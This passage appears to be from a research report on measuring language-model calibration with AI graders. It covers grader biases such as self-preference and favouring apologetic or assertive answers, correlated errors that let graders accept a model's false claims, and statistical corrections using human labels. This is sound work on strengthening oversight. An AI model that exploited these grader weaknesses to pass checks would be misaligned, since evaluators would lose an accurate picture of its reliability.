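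Later results on style are less uniform. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 graders which of two responses was safer when they differed only in an irrelevant apology at the start of one. The right verdict was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic version almost every time. Making the response longer had a much weaker effect, and several graders preferred the shorter version. When the two responses came from different models, adding an apology to one shifted the win rate by up to 15 points. The graders that agreed most with people were not reliably the hardest to sway. All 11 are now old models, but *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that even strong graders such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained highly susceptible to several of the 12 kinds of bias it covers.

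Of those 12 biases, the one concerning assertiveness matters most for calibration. If a grader favors assertive answers, its false acceptance rate will be highest where the model sounds most certain. An evaluator can delete a stated confidence such as "95%" before grading, but the grader will still see the answer's tone.

Self-preference is also hard to remove. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used tasks with requirements that a program can check, which leaves no room for differences of taste. When an answer failed a requirement, graders could be over 50% more likely to pass it if it was their own. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points.

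*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) accounts for the possibility that a grader prefers its own answer because that answer is better. For each medical answer, it compares the ranking given by the model that wrote it with the rankings given by other models. Every grader ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, including a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Telling the graders which model wrote each answer changed the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the names has little effect.

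An evaluator can avoid self-preference by choosing a grader from another company. But that grader will catch more of the model's wrong answers only if it doesn't make the same mistakes.

### How shared errors raise false acceptance

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study the simplest case, in which two models judge the same claims as true or false. They call it false agreement when both accept the same false claim. Let $e_1$ be the share of false claims that the first model accepts and $e_2$ the share that the second accepts. If their errors were independent, the rate of false agreement would be $e_1 e_2$. Otherwise it also depends on the correlation $\rho$ between their errors:

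$$\text{FA} = e_1 e_2 + \rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}.$$

The two error rates also set limits on the overlap, known as the Fréchet bounds:

$$\max(0,\; e_1 + e_2 - 1) \;\le\; \text{FA} \;\le\; \min(e_1, e_2).$$

False agreement can't exceed the error rate of the more accurate model, because every shared error is one of that model's errors. When both models accept more than half of the false claims, some overlap is unavoidable. With error rates of 10% and 5%, the models would both accept 0.5% of false claims if their errors were independent, but they could both accept as many as 5%, ten times as many. Each model's accuracy is therefore not enough to determine how often they are wrong together.

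Now let the first model be the one under test and the second its grader. Among the false claims that the model makes, the share that the grader accepts is FA divided by $e_1$, which is the false acceptance rate:

$$F = e_2 + \rho\sqrt{e_2(1-e_2)\,\frac{1-e_1}{e_1}}.$$

Suppose each accepts one false claim in five. The table applies the resulting rates to the model that claimed 95% and got 800 of 1,000 answers right, again with a grader that accepts every right answer.

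| Correlation between errors | False acceptance rate | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 84% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 88% |
| 0.50 | 60% | 92% |
| 0.69 | 75% | 95% |

Even independent errors hide part of the 15-point gap. A correlation of 0.25 hides about half of it, and 0.69 hides all of it.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on five sets of claims. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes too often, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims on average, and the correlation between their errors was about 0.25. At that correlation, an evaluator could easily underestimate the overconfidence in the example but would still see it. The models had to answer yes or no without reasoning first. The claims came from fixed datasets, and Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may correlate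 more strongly when one model judges text that another has written.

### Evidence from leaderboards and graders

Two larger surveys also found that models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

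Accurate models shared more of their errors than weaker ones did, even when they came from different companies. On the four-option questions, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with 5.5 points more agreement on wrong answers, while having the same developer added only 2.2 points. Faulty answer keys may account for some of this, because when the key is wrong, good models that agree on the right answer are counted as sharing an error.

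Kim and colleagues then used the best model from each company as a grader, and counted another model's answer as right whenever it matched the grader's. Each grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers that it had also given. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. On this evidence, grading the most capable model with a weaker one would tend to create false signs of overconfidence. But a grader that reads a persuasive explanation before deciding may be too lenient instead, as most graders were with the comments on students' programs.

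Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested graders that had to read free-text answers without a reference. They first measured how similar each pair of models was, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions. If $c_\text{obs}$ is the observed rate of agreement and $c_\text{exp}$ the rate that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach, the similarity is

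$$\kappa = \frac{c_\text{obs} - c_\text{exp}}{1 - c_\text{exp}}.$$

Goel and colleagues measure similarity using the probabilities that models give to each option, so two models count as similar only if they favour the same wrong options. All nine graders gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. The link remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

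One of the graders, Qwen2.5-72B, judged that the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B had answered 71% of the questions correctly. In the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right. If its free-text answers were no more accurate than that, the grader must have accepted at least half of the wrong ones. The same grader gave 67% to a Llama model that got 51% right in the multiple-choice version, so it ranked the two models in the wrong order.

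These results don't prove that similarity causes lenient grading. As Goel and colleagues acknowledge, proving it would require making a model less similar to its grader without making it less capable. They also found, across 130 models, that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. If that trend has continued, newer graders will make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them with the models they grade.

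More recent evidence supports this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three current graders, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no reasoning. Despite this difference, when the three graders judged the items on which Jev had made its most confident errors, 96.0% of their verdicts repeated the error. If the errors had been independent, 50.3% would have. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated those errors.

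The correct verdicts were human ratings, so part of the graders' shared error may be a shared difference from human habits. On most of the rating scales, Jev and the other graders were all stricter than the human raters, perhaps because the raters followed conventions that the instructions didn't mention. An evaluator who wants to know what people would say still has the same problem, because only about one in 25 of a second grader's verdicts on Jev's most confident mistakes would have disagreed with Jev.

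### Why adding graders helps less than it seems

If one grader can't be trusted, taking a vote among several works very well, provided their errors are independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The right answer was the majority verdict of 100 people.

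Kohli calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation $\bar{\rho}$, the effective number is

$$n_\text{eff} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\rho}}.$$

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that number above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%.

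All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 items, and 29 of those verdicts (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, we would expect about 0.02%. An evaluator who treated unanimous verdicts as certain would be overconfident too.

Ambiguity doesn't explain the result, although many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous. On a test of preferences with clear right answers, the panel was right 92.7% of the time but was worth only 1.99 independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step on the sentence pairs made their errors slightly more correlated. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth 5.8 independent judges on those pairs. This comparison favours people, because the right answers were the majority view of the same annotators.

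Choosing graders from different companies also helps only a little. In Kohli's panel, the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. When they interpreted the models' judgements a second way, false agreement was slightly higher across families than within them. False agreement varied much more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a particular pair is more useful than knowing who made the two models.

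Those figures come from activation probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's verdict from the numbers inside its network rather than its text. Probes lowered false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%, almost entirely because they were more accurate. The part due to chance overlap fell from 9.3 to 5.4 points, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0 to 3.7. This gives little sign that two models with the same wrong output differ internally.

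Another option is to let a minority of graders overrule the rest. Jain and colleagues rejected a comment whenever at least four of their 14 graders judged it invalid. This still accepted 95.5% of valid comments but caught only 31% of invalid ones, up from 19% under a majority vote.

### Catching shared errors without labels

Gorbett and colleagues also devised a way to prove that two models share errors without knowing the right answers. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. A model that accepts both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72 must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, even if nobody knows which it is. The share of pairs on which this happens is the consistency floor, and the true rate of false agreement can't be lower.

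Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of those 10 pairs, both models also accept the true claim. The floor is then 6%, and false agreement is 10%. In the other four pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip. When both models flip the same pair, their verdicts are consistent and identical, so they look the same as the verdicts of two models that are right.

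Analyzing the same verdicts differently cannot remove this blind spot. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" on a pair would leave every verdict unchanged but turn agreement on the truth into a shared flip. Training a model to be consistent makes the floor less informative, because it removes the contradictions the floor counts but can leave the flips in place. For example, a model with a settled false belief that two drugs are safe together will probably affirm that they are safe and deny that they are dangerous. If its grader has the same belief, the floor will be zero.

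The floor still detected a good deal of error in practice. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, and the floor alone showed that at least 2% to 11% were. However, the floor is reliable only if each claim is paired with a real opposite. If an AI wrote the opposites and sometimes produced a pair in which both claims were true, the floor would count errors that the models hadn't made.

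The floor gives a rate but identifies only the contradictions, so Gorbett and colleagues also tried to predict which other agreed claims were false. A detector trained on labeled examples separated shared errors from real agreement with an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar data, but only about 0.64 on new datasets.

### What a flawed grader still reveals

Even the most lenient grader here has $T$ larger than $F$, so its measured accuracy falls when true accuracy falls, if both rates stay the same. In the example, hiding the whole gap took a correlation of 0.69, well above the averages found by Gorbett and colleagues (0.25) and Kohli (0.39). If a model claimed 95% accuracy and was right 80% of the time, a grader with a correlation of 0.39 would measure its accuracy at about 90%. An evaluator would underestimate the problem but still have reason to look further.

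A grader that is much more accurate than the model catches most of the model's errors, however correlated their errors are. $F$ can't exceed $e_2/e_1$, by the upper Fréchet bound. If the model accepts 20% of false claims and the grader only 2%, the false acceptance rate is at most 10%, and the grader would report no more than 82% for the model in the example. Goel and colleagues found that the scores of more capable graders depended more on the accuracy of the answers. A much more accurate grader may not exist for the most capable models, but a weaker model with a reference answer, a search engine or the ability to run code can be more accurate on a particular question than a stronger one answering from memory.

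Disagreement between graders can also help reveal errors. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, on 319 items, they were right 90.9% of the time. On the other 681 items, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. The majority was wrong on about 280 items, and about 251 of these had at least one dissenting vote. People who reviewed every item with a dissenting vote would have seen about nine-tenths of the panel's errors, but they would have had to read about two-thirds of the items. Disagreement exposes fewer errors when there are only two readers. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests with probes, it revealed about 40% of the more accurate reader's errors.

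Disagreement between graders can also prove, without any labels, that some verdicts are wrong. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the fact that two graders who give different verdicts can't both be right. If the only possible verdicts are "right" and "wrong", exactly one grader is mistaken in each disagreement. Two graders that disagree on 60 of 1,000 answers have therefore made at least 60 errors between them, and one of them has made at least 30. Corrada-Emmanuel extends this reasoning to three possible verdicts and applies it to 25 comparisons graded by GPT-4 and a group of people. The counts alone proved that GPT-4 and the group could not both be right more than half the time on every kind of verdict. An alarm based on this reasoning never goes off by mistake if the questions have right answers, but it doesn't identify which grader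 is at fault, and it doesn't detect errors that all the graders share.

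## What a small set of independent labels can recover

Independent labels can expose errors that a model shares with all its graders, and a large gap takes only a few of them. Take again the model that gives 1,000 answers at 95% confidence and gets 800 right, while its grader reports 95%. A person who draws 100 of those answers at random and checks them without AI will find about 80 right. The margin of error is

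$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} \approx 0.08,$$

so the true accuracy is probably between 72% and 88%, which rules out the 95% the model claims. The grader's mistakes don't matter here, because the person never used its verdicts. With a gap this large, even 26 labels would give an 80% chance of noticing it.

Evaluators have to choose at random which answers to label. Someone who picks the answers that are quickest to look up will probably pick the ones the model was most likely to get right.

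A small set of labels gives imprecise estimates on its own, though. A hundred labels can't distinguish 80% from 86%, and checking 20 domains separately for a fall from 95% to 90% took 6,660 labels. A grader can mark as many answers as the evaluator likes, so statisticians have looked for ways to combine many grader verdicts with a few reliable labels.

### Correcting the grader's score

Write $m$ for the accuracy that the grader reports. As before, $T$ is the share of right answers it accepts and $F$ its false acceptance rate. Solving the equation for measured accuracy gives the true accuracy:

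$$a = \frac{m - F}{T - F}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example, about 20 of the 100 labeled answers are wrong. The grader accepted 15 of those, so $F$ is 0.75, and it accepted every right answer, so $T$ is 1. With $m = 0.95$, the formula gives $0.20/0.25 = 0.80$, which is the true figure.

Suppose the evaluator instead skips the labeling and uses a false acceptance rate of 0.50, measured last year on an older model. The same formula gives $0.45/0.50 = 0.90$. The evaluator would report a gap of five points when the real one is 15, and could not detect the mistake from the AI verdicts alone. This is a realistic danger, because in Fiedler's tests the same graders treated two models' biology answers very differently.

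The corrected figure also needs an honest margin of error. Lee and colleagues build one from three sources of uncertainty: the grader marked only $n$ answers, people labeled only $n_0$ wrong ones to estimate $F$, and they labeled only $n_1$ right ones to estimate $T$. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the standard error is

$$\frac{1}{T-F}\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n} + \frac{(1-a)^2F(1-F)}{n_0} + \frac{a^2\,T(1-T)}{n_1}}.$$

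An interval of two standard errors either side of the estimate is roughly a 95% interval. In their simulations, with 1,000 graded answers and 200 labels, such intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while intervals drawn around the grader's raw score almost never did.

Dividing by $T - F$ magnifies errors when the grader is lenient. In the example, it multiplies every error by four, and $F$ is estimated from only 20 wrong answers. Even with unlimited AI verdicts, the margin of error is about 15 points, twice that of the 100 labels alone. If the grader had accepted 17 of the 20 wrong answers, the formula would have given 67%, and if it had accepted 13, the formula would have given 86%.

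Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected estimate is better than one based on the labels alone. Their condition implies that, if the model is right half the time, a grader that is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers must identify about 85% of each correctly. The required accuracy rises to 89% for a model that is right 80% of the time and to 96% for one that is right 95% of the time. None of their seven graders met the condition on human preferences between chatbot replies, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than the weaker ones. The much smaller GPT-4.1 mini met it on an easier benchmark.

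They also suggest labeling more of the kind of answer that contributes most to the uncertainty. Here that means wrong answers, which nobody can identify before labeling them. An evaluator could deliberately write wrong answers, but a grader that shares the model's false beliefs would probably catch these more easily than the model's own errors, so the estimate of $F$ would be too low.

### Prediction-powered inference

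Another method uses the same labels more efficiently. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't estimate $T$ and $F$. It has three steps:

1. Let the grader mark a large number of answers, and take the share it accepts. In the example this is 95%.
2. On the randomly chosen labeled answers, find how far the grader's verdicts overstate accuracy. It accepted 95 of the 100 and people accepted 80, so the overstatement is 15 points.
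3. Subtract. The result is 80%.

With a large supply of AI verdicts, the only remaining uncertainty is in the second step, and the margin is about seven points. A refinement called PPI++ gives the AI verdicts a weight $\lambda$. If $\bar{y}$ is the share of labeled answers that people accepted and $m_L$ the share of the same answers that the grader accepted, the estimate is

$$\hat{a} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(m - m_L).$$

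A weight of 0 leaves the grader out, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. The best weight depends on how closely the grader's verdicts follow the labels, so a useless grader gets a weight near 0 and doesn't make the estimate worse. In the example, the best weight is about 0.84.

| Method, with 100 random labels | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 80% | 7.8 points |
| Corrected estimator | 80% | about 15 points |
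| PPI | 80% | 7.0 points |
| PPI++ | 80% | 7.0 points |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than the corrected estimator whenever the labeled answers are drawn at random from the set being evaluated. It also proves that, for right-or-wrong verdicts, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any such method can be.

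The comparison reverses when the labels come from the version before the update. Suppose that version was right 95% of the time, and the grader accepted all its right answers and 75% of its wrong ones. The grader then overstated the old version's accuracy by 3.75 points. Subtracting 3.75 points from the grader's 95% estimate for the new version gives 91.25%, far above the true 80%. The corrected estimator gives 80%, because it requires only that $T$ and $F$ stay the same, and here they did. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. They justify the assumption on the grounds that the grader and its instructions stay the same, but an update changes the answers that the grader reads. If the grader accepts the new version's errors more often, neither method works without new labels.

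Two further approaches aim to get more out of very few labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts the grader's error rates to a plausible range, then looks for the accuracy that best fits all the data. If the grader accepted 15 of 20 wrong answers, this method would keep $F$ between roughly 62% and 83%. The restriction stops a few unlucky labels from producing an absurd estimate, but it biases the estimate if the true rate is outside the range. The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9%, or up to about 30% when it treated the grader's confident and unconfident verdicts separately.

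UK AISI recommends a Bayesian model that estimates the tested model's performance and the grader's biases together. It treats each score as a weighted sum of possible influences, such as which model wrote the answer and whether a person or an AI graded it, and estimates a range of plausible values for each weight. An evaluator can use these estimates to check whether the AI grader favours one model, or how lenient it is compared with people, though the comparison with people still requires human grades.

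### How many labels a grader can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how much any unbiased method of this kind could ever save. They measure the saving as a factor $\tau$: if $\tau$ is 2, then 100 labels combined with unlimited AI verdicts are as good as 200 labels alone. The limit depends only on the correlation $\rho$ between the grader's verdicts and the true ones:

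$$\tau \le \frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}.$$

They then prove that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half, and so $\tau$ is at most 2, if the grader's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers are. Such a grader is of little use because it could reach that accuracy by approving everything. With a model that is 80% accurate, its verdicts would then be right 80% of the time but contain no information.

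The saving is usually smaller than the theorem's maximum factor of two. The grader in the example is right about 85% of the answers, slightly more than the model, so the theorem's limit doesn't apply. Even so, $\rho^2$ is only 0.21, and 100 labels combined with the grader's judgments give the same precision as 127 labels alone. When Dorner and colleagues used the leading models of 2024 as graders on a multiple-choice exam, the factor stayed below 2 except when the graded model was far weaker than the grader. They report that earlier applications of PPI rarely gained the equivalent of 50% more labels.

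Letting the grader give a probability instead of a yes or no helped somewhat. Llama 3.1 405B then cut the number of labels needed by slightly more than a factor of 2 when it graded a model about five points less accurate than itself, but by less than a factor of 2 when it graded the stronger Claude 3.5. These models are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on the choice of models. For the evaluator with 20 domains, a grader no better than the model would at best reduce the labels needed from 6,660 to about 3,330.

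The limit is higher when grading is easier than answering. If the grader makes only a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 20. A grader with a reference answer or the ability to run code may be that accurate. The theorem also applies to human graders. If crowdworkers are less accurate than the model they check, their verdicts help little more than an AI grader's, and the evaluator still needs experts.

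### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

To save human effort, many evaluators accept the verdict when the grader is confident and have people judge only the remaining answers, instead of a random sample. This works only if the grader is unsure about the answers it misjudges.

Suppose the grader in the example is unsure about 200 of the 1,000 answers, including 30 of the 150 wrong answers it accepted. People label those 200 and correct all 30 errors, which lowers measured accuracy from 95% to 92%. That still leaves 12 points of the original 15-point overestimate. Labeling a random sample of 200 instead would have put the accuracy between about 74% and 86%.

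*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often graders are confident when wrong, by having them choose the better of two responses and give a probability. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs with objectively right answers, GPT-6 Astra had confidence of 90% or more in 25% of its errors. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the figure was 68%, so people who saw only its verdicts below 90% confidence would miss about two-thirds of its errors. Jev, the classifier that returns probabilities without reasoning, had the lowest share of the three, at 12%.

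Escalation worked well with Jev. Before the test, Li and colleagues set a confidence threshold of 90%, and they passed every verdict below it to GPT-6. On 1,610 new pairs, about a third of the verdicts went to GPT-6, and that third contained 85% of Jev's errors. The combination was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. If perfect human reviewers had replaced GPT-6, only about 22 wrong verdicts, or 1.4%, would have remained. Having them review a random sample of the same size would have left a margin of error of about three points, so for this grader on these questions, escalation would have been the better use of their time.

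The threshold has to suit the task. When Li and colleagues chose one from 96 pairs, only 32 of them from JudgeBench, it lost almost five points on JudgeBench. In a later live test on two new sets of questions, they chose a threshold for each from 100 labeled pairs. The combination matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, but it had to escalate 74% of the pairs. They also required even a pessimistic estimate from the 100 labels to show a loss of no more than two points, which reduced the risk of a larger loss from about 45% to about 5%.

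Confidence was least useful where the grader was being misled. When the worse response was more elaborately written, Jev was wrong in 7.9% of its confident verdicts, compared with 1.5% when the better response was more elaborate. On general prose with no reference to check against, Jev and two GPT models agreed with human labels only 53% to 56% of the time, with average confidence above 90%. Jev's confidence there was no better than chance at separating correct verdicts from wrong ones (AUROC 0.498), so no confidence threshold could have helped.

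Rao and Callison-Burch reached a more pessimistic conclusion about the same classifier. Other graders repeated 96% of its most confident errors, and repetition was most common where Jev was most confident. Escalation does not pass those confident verdicts to other graders. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, passing Jev's doubtful verdicts to graders from their companies' faster, lower-priced ranges never gained more than 2.7 points over the best single grader. The three graders also repeated 86.5% of the most confident errors made by a second classifier, which came from another company and had a different underlying model. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been 47.9%. The pattern did not appear on one set of essays.

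The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Rao and Callison-Burch mostly used human ratings of essays and conversations, where all the graders may have missed the same unwritten conventions. JudgeBench has right answers that a stronger model can work out, and GPT-6 corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors there. An evaluator can't know in advance which situation applies, but can find out from a few labels. In the worked example, 100 random labels from the 800 confident verdicts would reveal about 15 wrong answers that the grader had accepted, enough to show that its confidence didn't indicate whether it was right.

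### Graders' own calibration

One way to try to correct an overconfident grader is to fit a curve that adjusts its stated confidence to match labels on a set of answers. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether a curve fitted in one domain works in another. They used eight domains, from mathematics to summaries, and mostly small open models as graders. Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter curve, made the grader's Brier score worse in 34% of transfers between domains. Temperature scaling, which has one parameter and pulls every confidence towards or away from 50%, made it worse in 13%. When they fitted the temperature to just 16 labels from the new domain, that fell to 9%.

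Four somewhat larger graders started out better calibrated, and the transferred Platt curve made their calibration worse more often than not. It also made Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only large commercial model in the study, worse on average, while a curve fitted to 16 local labels improved it. Each domain had only 40 questions, so single results are noisy, but Li and colleagues saw the same problem with Jev. The temperature fitted to one set of questions sharpened Jev's confidence, while the temperatures fitted to two others softened it. On new questions, the fitted adjustments helped in one case and hurt in two.

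Recalibrating with a curve that always rises also can't change how verdicts rank by confidence, as Afrin and Shihab prove in passing. If a grader is more confident in a shared error than in most of its correct verdicts, it still will be after recalibration, and people who review the least confident verdicts first will reach that error late.

Confidence estimated from a grader's internal activity can be better calibrated than the confidence the grader states. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to estimate from this activity how likely a grader's verdict is to be right. They tested six graders on pairs of answers to mathematics, coding and knowledge questions. Calibration error was between 0.07 and 0.21 for stated confidence and between 0.02 and 0.08 for the probes. The probes also did better than stated confidence on JudgeBench, which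 was not in their training data.

On RewardBench, an easier set where the graders were usually right, the probes were too cautious. Their calibration error was between 0.07 and 0.19 across the same six graders, and each grader's stated confidence was better calibrated. Overly cautious probes send people some verdicts they didn't need to check, which is less harmful than missing errors. But the probes were trained on thousands of labeled examples, and they need access to the grader's internal activity, which companies seldom give outsiders.

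### Where independent labels come from

Testing a model's answer directly is often the easiest way to label it right or wrong. Evaluators can run a program against its tests, and a laboratory can try a proposed chemical synthesis. Afrin and Shihab labeled code by running it and mathematics by checking the final number. They couldn't check summaries this way, so they counted the words each summary shared with a reference and used a small language model to decide borderline cases. Even good tests can miss bugs, so a pass establishes only what the test covers.

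Formal proof gives the strongest labels where it applies. Proof-checking software verifies every step mechanically, regardless of how persuasive the argument sounds. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original question, because otherwise a valid proof of the wrong statement would count as a correct answer.

For predictions, the label is the outcome. The evaluator records the model's answer and confidence, then compares them with what happened. No AI can bias the result if someone decided beforehand what would count as a correct answer. However, the outcome may not be known until after the tested version of the model has been replaced.

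Everything else needs experts, whose labels are expensive and hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), which compares language models with expert judgement on executives' decisions, notes that a new group of experts would produce different numbers, and that adding newer models gets harder as the original experts become unavailable. A change of experts can therefore look like a change in the model's calibration. An evaluator can separate the two by having the new experts regrade some of the old answers.

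Labels from experts and benchmarks can also be wrong. Li and colleagues had a team member recheck disputed items without seeing the original labels or the graders' verdicts. In one set of factual questions, Jev and GPT-6 had both disagreed with the labels on 26 items, and the evidence didn't support 24 of those labels. Errors like these matter most at high confidence. If labelers wrongly reject 3% of right answers, a model that is 99% confident and right 99% of the time will score about 96% and look overconfident.

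### When the labels come from AI after all

Suppose annotators secretly paste a share $s$ of the answers into an AI that shares many of the model's errors and copy its verdict, and that this AI accepts every right answer and 75% of the wrong ones. The labels then overstate accuracy by $s(1-a)F$. For the model that is right 80% of the time, the results are:

| Share of labels copied | Accuracy according to the labels | Range from 100 labels |
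|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 72% to 88% |
| 30% | 84.5% | 77% to 92% |
| 70% | 90.5% | 85% to 96% |
| All | 95% | 91% to 99% |

At 30%, the labels are still inconsistent with the model's stated 95%, but at 70% they no longer are, and collecting more labels only narrows the range around the wrong figure. PPI and the corrected estimator can't correct this, because both assume the labels are right.

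Researchers sometimes openly replace human labels with AI labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested graders on 54 directories of code. Human experts had scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts had labeled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with another model. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) used a small language model to decide whether a grader's complaint pointed to the right passage, and no person audited its decisions. Tests that don't involve that model also support the paper's main claims, and the paper recommends giving those tests more weight.

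Annotators may use AI without mentioning it, and even those trying to avoid it may come across AI-written text in a web search. An evaluator can reduce the risk by supplying the reference material and having annotators work without other tools. The evaluator can also plant questions on which popular AI models are known to share a distinctive wrong answer. Annotators who keep giving those answers have probably been asking an AI. Seeing an AI's verdict before forming their own may also sway annotators, so the evaluator should hide the grader's verdicts until the labels are in.

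### Where there are no labels

In some domains nobody can supply independent labels in time. Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistical method can then guarantee calibration without further assumptions. Two domains could have questions, answers and grader's scores that look the same, even though 25% of the answers are right in one and 75% in the other. Without labels, any method must give the same accuracy estimate for both, so it will be off by at least 25 percentage points in one.

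The evaluator can still show how much the accuracy estimate depends on the missing information. If the grader reports 95% accuracy and accepts every right answer, a false acceptance rate between 10% and 75% means the true accuracy is between 94% and 80%. Publishing that range is more honest than publishing 95%, but the range is only as reliable as the guess about the grader.

Labels may also become available later. If the evaluator stores a random sample of answers now, with the model's version and stated confidence, experts or later events can show whether some of them were correct. Until then, the model's confidence in that domain is untested.

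## Whether checking AI with AI is viciously circular

Where nobody can supply independent labels, evaluators can only compare one AI's verdicts with another's. Even where labels exist, AI has often helped choose the questions, read the transcripts and explain the figures. A sceptic can turn this dependence into an argument:

1. A verdict on a model is only as good as the sources the evaluator used to reach it.
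2. Those sources now include AI.
3. Evaluators judge the reliability of that AI partly with AI.
4. A source cannot certify its own reliability.
5. So the verdict gives no independent support to the claim that the model is calibrated.

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) similarly argues that when language models judge language models, a model's judgement is used to justify other judgements of the same kind. On this view, the circularity comes from the system's design, so neither a better model nor a better calibrated grader can remove it.

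### What evaluators actually rely on

The first premise is true only of sources whose mistakes could change the verdict. Suppose people judge 950 of a model's 1,000 answers and an AI judges the other 50. Even if the AI gets all 50 wrong, the measured accuracy changes by at most five percentage points. If the AI judges all 1,000, its mistakes could change the measured accuracy to almost any value. How much an evaluation uses AI matters less than how far the AI's errors could change the result.

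The second premise is true of most large evaluations, but the third is only partly true. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) surveys the use of AI to judge AI graders, but notes that researchers typically assess graders by comparing them with human judgements. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) introduces SAGE, a set of tests that assesses graders without human labels. To show that SAGE works, however, the researchers compared its results with two established benchmarks that have labels.

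*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) describes one such chain of checks, which ends with a person. The researchers' first evaluator was a program that looked for matching text and signs of refusal, and it was right only 68.8% of the time. For example, it failed to recognise "not a real syndrome" as a denial. They replaced it with programmed checks for plain facts and AI-assisted classification for open questions. One of the researchers then reviewed 80 random items and agreed with the new evaluator on 75. Of the five it got wrong, it was too generous on two and too strict on three. The researchers took this to suggest that it had no systematic bias, but five disagreements are too few to support that. Even if the evaluator's errors were twice as likely to be generous as strict, a set of five would include two or fewer generous ones about one time in five.

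### Whether a source can vouch for itself

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, which philosophers have debated at length. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, uses the example of a goldfinch outside a kitchen window. One person sees the bird and a second looks out to check, using eyesight to test eyesight. A camera doesn't help, because somebody has to look at the photograph. If 97% of a large sample of such beliefs turned out to be true, that would seem good evidence that the senses are reliable, but we would have used the senses to check every belief in the sample.

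Alston calls this epistemic circularity, which means relying on a source to establish that the same source is reliable. In ordinary circular reasoning, the conclusion is one of the premises. Here, the reliability of the senses is not one of the premises, but people take it for granted when they accept them.

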